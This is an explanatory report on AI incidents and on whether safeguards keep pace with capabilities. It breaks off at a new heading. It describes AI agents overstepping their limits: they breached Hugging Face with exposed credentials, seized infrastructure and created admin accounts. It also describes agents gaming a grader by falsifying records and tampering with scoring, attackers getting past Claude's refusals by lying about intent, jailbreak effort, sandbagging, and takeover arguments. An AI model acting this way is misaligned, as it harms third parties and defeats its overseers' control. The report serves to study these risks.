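These are mostly accidents with conventional machines, and they often happened without a broken part or a harmful aim. In one case from the OSHA manual, a service worker cleaned a dirty light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that work could resume, and the robot struck the worker. Every component worked as designed, but nobody had made sure that the robot could not restart with a person inside its work area. In DeepMind's terms, this was a mistake rather than misalignment, because the robot's program had no information that a person was there.

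The low number of deaths is good evidence that fences, automatic stops and proper shutdown procedures work, but it is not evidence that robots steered by language models will have acceptable aims, because a robot that repeats a fixed sequence of movements has little opportunity to pursue anything else.

Accident records contain even less information about humanoids, because Layne's figures end in 2017 and the Ohio figures in 2020, before companies began using humanoids in any numbers. A video of a humanoid thrashing is not enough to establish the cause. For example, if technicians hang a robot from a crane and leave its balancing program on, the program's corrections have no effect because the robot's feet are off the ground. The program may then make larger and larger corrections until the robot thrashes violently, a control fault that would look like rage. To find out whether a robot was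 instead pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, investigators would need its sensor readings, the commands sent to its motors and, if a language model was in charge, a record of how the model chose the action.

### What software agents can borrow

The most useful idea to borrow from robot safety is a simple limit that the agent cannot change. If an agent pays bills, the bank can refuse any payment above a certain amount, though it would also have to limit the total, since small payments add up. If the agent only needs to read a database, it can be given a password that doesn't let it alter or delete anything. Such a limit works whether the agent is faulty, misaligned or under an attacker's control.

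Software agents may share the humanoid's stopping problem. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. This is easier to prevent than a humanoid falling when it loses power, because designers can keep the old copy until the transfer is complete, which makes it safe to stop the agent at any moment.

Robot engineers can also work from a list of known hazards, such as the one in an annex to the revised ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025). Such a list is feasible because an arm bolted to the floor has limited reach and force. An agent with internet access has no such limits. In AISI's supply-chain simulation, GPT-6 Astra created false identities to deceive software developers, a hazard that the designer of a hacking exercise could easily have left off a list. Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore more dependable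 than listing what it must not do.

The failure rates are even harder to transfer to AI agents. Engineers can measure how fast a relay wears out, and that rate does not depend on whether the robot would finish sooner without the relay. A capable agent, however, may look for gaps in its limits if they would help it complete its task.

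## The record of real incidents

Real incidents have victims and happen under conditions that nobody planned, while experiments show what AI systems do under conditions that researchers chose. But the public hears of an incident only if somebody notices it and decides to disclose it.

### How incidents become known

Developers are usually the main source of information about an incident because they have the logs, but their first reports are often incomplete. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how OpenAI later updated its report on the Hugging Face breach to add that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. Dubach doesn't count this as a failure, since a dated correction lets readers see what changed.

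Victims can also reveal an incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced the breach on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The blog post *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argues that the discovery was partly luck, because OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its role once Hugging Face went public.

Outside investigators can check a developer's account, but only on terms the developer accepts. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to carry out the investigation reported in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on seven questions with the investigators and could remove any non-public information, though the investigators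 could say if a removal mattered. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the agents' misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause, which could take months.

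Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so their contents depend partly on what journalists choose to cover. They also can't include incidents that nobody noticed, which can make careful developers look worse than less careful ones. If one developer detects eight of its ten incidents in a year, another detects five of its 50, and both publish everything they know, the first appears to have the worse record.

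### Documented misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The group got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

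Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Its report is evidence that agents can already do most of the work in a real espionage campaign, but the 80–90% figure is the company's own estimate, and some security specialists complained that it had published no technical evidence they could check. The model's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to verify its results because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

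Ordinary criminals have used the same tool. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one of them used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish the data.

Anthropic could find these cases because it hosts the model and can see what customers do with it. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer in this way, and a victim can rarely tell which model an attacker used, if any. A small number of known cybercrimes with open-weight models would therefore be weak evidence of the true number.

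The evidence on sexual images is better because offenders share them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a single month of 2023. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them.

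Adults are victims too. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular individuals, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. A download isn't necessarily an offence, and one download can produce any number of images, so this figure measures how easy the tools are to get rather than how many people they have harmed.

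### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of rogue systems began as ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and was told to retrieve a secret text using only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Wijk and colleagues report that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

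Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. In OpenAI's own testing, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but they could all install software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

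Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its secret texts, so they could produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything. They didn't submit these answers because they had concluded, from a published paper about the test, that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers would have received full marks, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected.

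The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their work and tamper with the grading. One agent with a large computing budget coordinated much of this. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks.

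The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents made the company's servers reveal confidential data and then run the agents' commands. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

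Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most had several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They conclude that the main motive was to understand the grader, whereas OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions.

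Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, but also that the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. It carried on. Another refused to participate because it considered the activity malicious. A third kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed e-mailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another objected that this was manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

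OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also broke into a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal. Much of the activity stopped early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect some outside process caused it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

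### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | None known |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July |
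| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | The staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the software store, and staff find that someone has taken control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and restarts the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
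| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates and stops the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is the last step. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

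Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first break-in and 69 days after the first message between agents. The monitoring tool had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the people who investigated it misjudged how serious it was, so quicker alarms alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

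The delay also let the problem spread inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store. They then gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

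OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. It believes its newer safeguards would have prevented much of what happened, and says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had made a better decision than the one made on 27 June.

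### Other incidents involving agents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, in some cases as early as April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

In ten runs of AISI's live tests, agents acted against real people or organisations. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* mentions an AISI evaluation in which a Claude agent tried to put malicious code into a piece of open-source software. OpenAI says the AISI incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies, not just OpenAI's, have built unauthorised message boards.

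The longest delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent gained access on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Whoever ran the agent may have known sooner, so the 84 days measure only how long the government was unaware.

The times in the table have a similar problem, because some run to detection and others only to disclosure.

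| Case | Source of harm | Safeguard that failed | What revealed it | Time to discovery | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Misuse of a hosted model | Refusal training | Anthropic's monitoring | Unknown | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Data theft with Claude Code, 2025 | Misuse of a hosted model | Refusal training | Anthropic's investigation | Unknown | At least 17 organisations |
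| Sexual images of children, 2023 | Misuse of downloadable models | None that offenders could not avoid offline | The charity's analysts | Unknown | 2,978 illegal images on one forum in a month |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Rogue agents | Isolation; response to alerts | The victim, then an alert at OpenAI | 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 41 servers, four private code repositories, private data |
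| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Agents in tests with faulty settings | Isolation | Anthropic's disclosure | Up to about four months | Three organisations, 15 systems |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | Rogue agents | Instructions; limits on internet use | AISI's report | Unknown | Unsanctioned actions in ten runs |
| Medicare, 2026 | An AI agent | Unknown | A report to the government | 84 days to the report | Unknown |

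In the misuse cases, people got past safeguards in or around the model, while in the test incidents the environment failed to contain the agents. Many of these failures had ordinary remedies, which fits the Singapore Consensus's judgement that many incidents were preventable. But a remedy for one group would have done little for the other. For example, better isolation at OpenAI would not hinder someone misusing a downloaded image model.

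### Was it a rehearsal for a takeover?

Paul Christiano treated the Hugging Face case as a serious warning in a series of lectures in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking for himself. In his introduction to the version he and Christiano published, Rob Wiblin summarises the argument by saying that the incident "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. Wiblin says the incident lacked two main elements of such an attempt: treating humans as obstacles and aiming for full control.

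Christiano told reporters that such incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", but that more powerful systems with broader training could cause irreversible ones, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He worries that agents already treat technical barriers as problems to solve and might one day treat people the same way.

Several findings by Wijk and colleagues support the comparison. The agents acquired access and computing resources that nobody had given them, recruited others, divided the work and kept it going when individual agents stopped. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% managed it on a small scale.

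But most of these steps would also appear in an ordinary hacking campaign, so one can infer little about the aim from their order. The aim was narrow. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed falsifying records were trying to deceive the automated grader, not people. Reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, such as giving a malicious code change a harmless description, was rare and weak. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited or told the others that the credentials had stopped working. One would expect a system fighting for control to behave differently.

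These findings are not conclusive. The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, so its summaries may make the agents look less deceptive than they were. The questions the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances, which matters most for Christiano's argument.

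An essay in Breakthrough Journal takes nearly the opposite view. Its two authors, who say they are not AI experts, see little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". They argue that training had rewarded cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a badly secured environment with the usual safeguards turned off. They also say that every high-profile incident happened in tests meant to push models to their limits, and that no clear evidence exists of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

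OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned environments, and that these breakouts became more common over part of one training run. It had also given many agents the same password, and it restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the software store. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

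The argument about volition is weaker. An agent can be rogue without a will of its own if it acts outside its authorisation and has information showing that it is doing so. Wijk and colleagues found that information in the agents' written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes a similar point, that a system can be misaligned while trying to do what someone told it to do. The behaviour is still misaligned even though its origin in training explains it.

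CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. More than 90% of the long-standing agents on the message board joined an attack that the company had never asked for. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws in commercial software, so they might have breached even a more carefully configured environment.

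The behaviour began during ordinary training tasks, not extreme tests. In May, the agents that first tried to break into the software store and left notes for one another were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing protein file. Both tasks happened to be impossible. The models were not commercial products, which have safeguards these agents lacked. But developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else gets them, so a failure during internal use can still affect outsiders, as it did Hugging Face.

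Christiano and the Breakthrough authors draw different conclusions, but both think that training taught the agents to cheat. They disagree mainly over what more capable agents would do with the same habits, and one incident can't settle that. On that question, the willingness of some agents to sacrifice their own scores deserves more study, because simple score-seeking does not explain it. OpenAI thinks that training agents to collaborate through an approved tool also led them to collaborate through unapproved channels. If so, a habit the company had taught on purpose became dangerous in a new setting.

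Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, holds a view closer to Christiano's. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident a major warning shot and fears it might be the last.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which incident reports seldom include. For the Hugging Face case, the best public figure is "tens of thousands" of agents. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and less than 1% if there were 80,000. Neither percentage would apply to OpenAI's other tests, let alone to customers who use agents for office work.

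The 700 agents' failures were also not independent, so for predicting the next incident they are closer to one event than to 700. Most of the agents joined after finding a message board where others were already at work. If the first agent had not left its message, there might have been no attack, or another agent might have started one a day later.

AISI's ten runs out of 122 give a rate of about 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. But the runs all come from one hacking challenge, and the figure combines several models.

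A rise in reported incidents would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Agents might be misbehaving more often, companies might be running more of them, or people might be looking harder after a famous case. Since July, OpenAI has used AI models to search millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so developers can count uneventful runs if they choose. If they published the number of runs searched, the number of serious cases found and the share of known cases the search missed, outsiders could calculate each developer's rate of serious cases and see whether it was falling.

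## Are safeguards falling behind? Trend data and pauses

According to the lag argument, dangerous capabilities arrive faster than developers can build safeguards against them. Testing this claim requires comparing how fast AI systems gain capabilities with how fast safeguards improve. Researchers have measured the growth of capabilities fairly well, but the evidence on safeguards comes from only a few comparisons between models.

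### How fast capabilities grow

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, where "length" means how long the task would take a skilled person. On later readings of its figures, this length has doubled roughly every four months. If it doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose developers need a year to build a safeguard. With a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows 8-fold in that year, or 64-fold if the safeguard takes two years. If models can manage one-hour tasks at the start, their successors would manage eight-hour tasks (a full working day) after one year and 64-hour tasks (eight working days) after two.

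The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has a separate series for cybersecurity. The tasks that models could complete without help grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and treated that as an upper bound, so the true growth may have been faster. The difference between four and eight months matters most for safeguards that take a long time to build:

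| Time needed to build the safeguard | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 8-fold | 64-fold |

Both series have limits. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and the tasks are better defined than most real work. AISI's task lengths are experts' estimates of how long a person would need. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The leading models have reached that range, so METR's measurements can no longer show whether the growth is continuing.

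The tests may also underestimate what a model can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, such as its instructions and the tools it could use, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. In a related comparison, the model needed to produce only about 13% as much text to reach the same score with AISI's best software as with an unimproved version. A model can therefore become more capable after its release without further training, and safeguards matched to the results of pre-release tests may be too weak some months later.

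### Why task length does not measure danger

A long task can be harmless, such as converting a company's old accounts to a new format, while a short one, such as using a stolen password, can do great damage. The harm also depends on how well the target defends itself and whether anyone notices in time. If task length grows 64-fold, the expected harm might grow by much more than that or hardly at all.

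AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model would copy itself to other computers, come closer to measuring danger. Success on a set of 11 tasks rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in the summer of 2025. But the tasks were simplified versions of single steps, and a real attempt would need every step to succeed in order without anyone noticing. The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and keep their access to it.

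In 2025 AISI likewise found that models rarely got far in a simulated attack on a whole network. That finding is out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra has solved one of AISI's simulated company networks. Current models' inability to complete a step of an attack is weak reassurance if the next generation may be able to complete it.

In biology, written tests and laboratory work can give very different results. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write plans for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would have been 54%. Yet in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. The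 two results are compatible, because writing a plan is only one step in a project and the laboratory trial was small.

### How hard safeguards are to defeat

AISI also measures safeguards by having expert testers pose as attackers. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that makes a model comply with many kinds of harmful request. In tests concerning biological misuse, they needed ten minutes and a published method to jailbreak one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new method for another released six months later.

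This is roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. If it were a steady trend, the effort would double about every five weeks, much faster than task length does. Two models are too few to show a trend, however, and biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The comparison is good evidence that a safeguard can improve quickly when a company works on it, but it does not establish that safeguards in general are catching up.

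The better safeguard may still not have been good enough. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and seven hours is about one working day for one expert. A novice would probably need far longer, unless an expert published the method.

Safeguards against misuse outside biology improved much more slowly. AISI usually found them easier to defeat than those for biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Basic, widely known methods worked on some recent models, while others withstood many hours of expert work. AISI attributes most of this variation to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences, and to which products they choose to protect.

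More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' resistance to attacks from a public competition with their scores on a difficult science test. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read messages that a weaker monitoring program cannot.

For misalignment, the trend is less favourable. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was usually harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI now says that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. AISI found something similar when it tested ways to detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes of small models' internal activity worked well on easy and hard tasks, but on a larger model with a more complicated task, both the probes and monitors that read the model's output were less accurate.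 AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found no sign of models sandbagging without being told to, but it used one of these output monitors, which it acknowledges could have missed cases.

Evidence about money and staff is patchy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that revenue from leading models had grown by over 400% in a year, and that investment in AI during 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will move more than 100 others. This is a substantial shift for a company of its size, but the number transferred is not enough to determine what share of Anthropic's research goes into safety, or whether its safety work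 is growing faster than its work on capabilities. If companies published totals for both kinds of work every year, outsiders could follow the trend.

### The open-weight deadline

A company can keep improving the safeguards on a model it hosts. But once someone releases an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, attackers can remove that model's refusals and use it instead. The hosted model's safeguards will then have only delayed attackers' access to the ability.

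AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It gives software companies time to repair vulnerable programs, governments time to pass laws, and defenders time to use the new ability themselves. The buffer can also end without an open release. Better training methods have quickly lowered the cost of building a model with any given ability, so more and more groups can afford to build their own.

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones differ, partly because they cover different abilities. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, puts the gap at about four months. AISI estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks, and its trends report gave a general range of four to eight months, based on outside data. The Singapore Consensus gives 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. These figures are compatible. AISI also reports that the gap had narrowed over two years.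 If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, a model three months behind the leader could manage tasks about 60% as long, and one twelve months behind, tasks an eighth as long.

How much the gap helps depends on how long the defences take to put in place. In an invented example, a company might need two months after a dangerous ability appears to put a good safeguard on its hosted model, while society might need twelve months to prepare for attackers who have the ability.

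| Gap before a comparable open-weight model | Months for which the hosted safeguard denies attackers the ability | Months between the open-weight release and society being ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 9 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 5 | 5 |
| 12 months | 10 | 0 |

If the company needed six months instead of two, and open-weight models caught up in three or four, the safeguard would come too late to keep the ability from attackers. For misuse, the safeguard lag is therefore tolerable only if it is short compared with the open-weight gap. A developer can help a little by having the safeguard ready on the day of release. To help much more, society has to prepare faster or open-weight developers have to withhold the ability, for example by filtering the training data.

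Preparing faster may be difficult because AI also adds to the work. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by over 1,000%. These discoveries help defenders only if they install fixes before attackers find the same flaws. Partly for such reasons, the 2026 edition of the Consensus added a separate research area for resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and failures.

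The deadline applies less directly to misaligned systems. If a company isolates its agents properly, the isolation still works after someone else releases an open-weight model. The danger is that other people can then run equally capable agents without isolation.

### Reasons to doubt that the gap is widening

Safeguards may have no chance of keeping up if AI speeds up its own development enough. Anthropic's chief executive claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. However, Anthropic's system card from the same month found no sustained doubling of research speed.

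The two statements can both be true. If researchers worked 50% faster and progress depended only on their speed, a doubling time of four months would fall to about 2.7 months, which would be a serious acceleration even though research speed had not doubled. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take a fixed time to run. The system card is therefore good evidence against a runaway process by September, but weak evidence against a moderate acceleration.

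Many organisations have also been slow to give agents important work. The Singapore Consensus lists worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adoption, even though companies released many more agents in 2025. Slow adoption gives developers time to find failures while little depends on the system. It does not protect against criminals, who adopt what works, or against failures inside the laboratories, which use their newest models first.

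AI can also shorten the lag. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced known alignment failures in days, and the tools that find software flaws can help repair them. These gains are largest where a test already exists.

Perhaps the best reason to doubt that safeguards are falling behind is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, known methods had not been put into use, a problem the Singapore Consensus describes as a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice. More research time would not close that gap, but rules, audits or liability might. The argument that safeguards are falling behind is strongest for open-weight models and for the monitoring of models' reasoning. It does not fit biological misuse of the best-protected hosted models, where the effort attackers needed rose sharply.

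### Pauses and shelved releases

The pace of development depends on decisions as well as technology. In 2026, two leading companies decided several times to stop or delay part of their work.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents involving its agents |
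| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | More time for safety and security; no incident |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | They did not meet its standards for more capable models |

In one of the incidents that led to the September pause, an agent reached a public chatbot while working on a training task. OpenAI said it used the pause for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training also date from September.

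Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic wants to make its models' behaviour more reliable and protect their parameters from theft. It has found and corrected more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. We can't tell how much safer the company is without knowing how serious those problems were, but the number suggests that it had a large backlog of known kinds of work.

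These decisions are evidence about the fourth premise of the lag argument, that competition shortens the time available. They show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive, but not that competition has little influence. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company also kept releasing products after its chief executive called for a slowdown. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that it announced two improved models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

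The delays are also short compared with the trend. If task length doubles every four months and every leading developer had waited six weeks, models at any later date would manage tasks about 21% shorter than they otherwise would. Only one company waited, and its smaller research projects continued, so it may recover part of the lost time when training starts. The direct effect on capabilities is slight, so the delay is worthwhile mainly if the company completes repairs it would otherwise have postponed.

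Holding back a release protects against a narrower range of harm than holding back training. Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Sambad English reports that Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while testing continued, which does address the danger from unreleased models.

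### Speed limits and thresholds

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the acceleration he attributed to AI itself, and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards and pace. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

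*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns these steps into an outline for a law. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, and independent testers would examine it. According to Diario TI, regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but does not propose values for the thresholds.

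The most specific proposal is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further leading models. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of how long such a wait should be. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages about 14 days after the first one, and the company understood what its agents had done after 69 days. Two weeks might be enough to see the first signs of a problem but too short to understand them. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered most or all of that period. One case is a weak basis for a rule, and OpenAI's monitoring has improved since. Still, even two weeks is longer than the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra.

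On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

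OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model reads a text of *N* words and gives each word that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*. Its perplexity is

(1/*p₁* × 1/*p₂* × … × 1/*p_N*)^(1/*N*).

If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

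Perplexity is precise and usually improves steadily as models get better, which makes it attractive for tracking progress, but it has serious weaknesses as a legal threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity would also miss the kind of improvement AISI got by giving a model better tools. A developer could stay below the threshold and still build a far more capable agent, so regulators would also need to test directly for dangerous abilities.

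### Would slowing down make AI safer?

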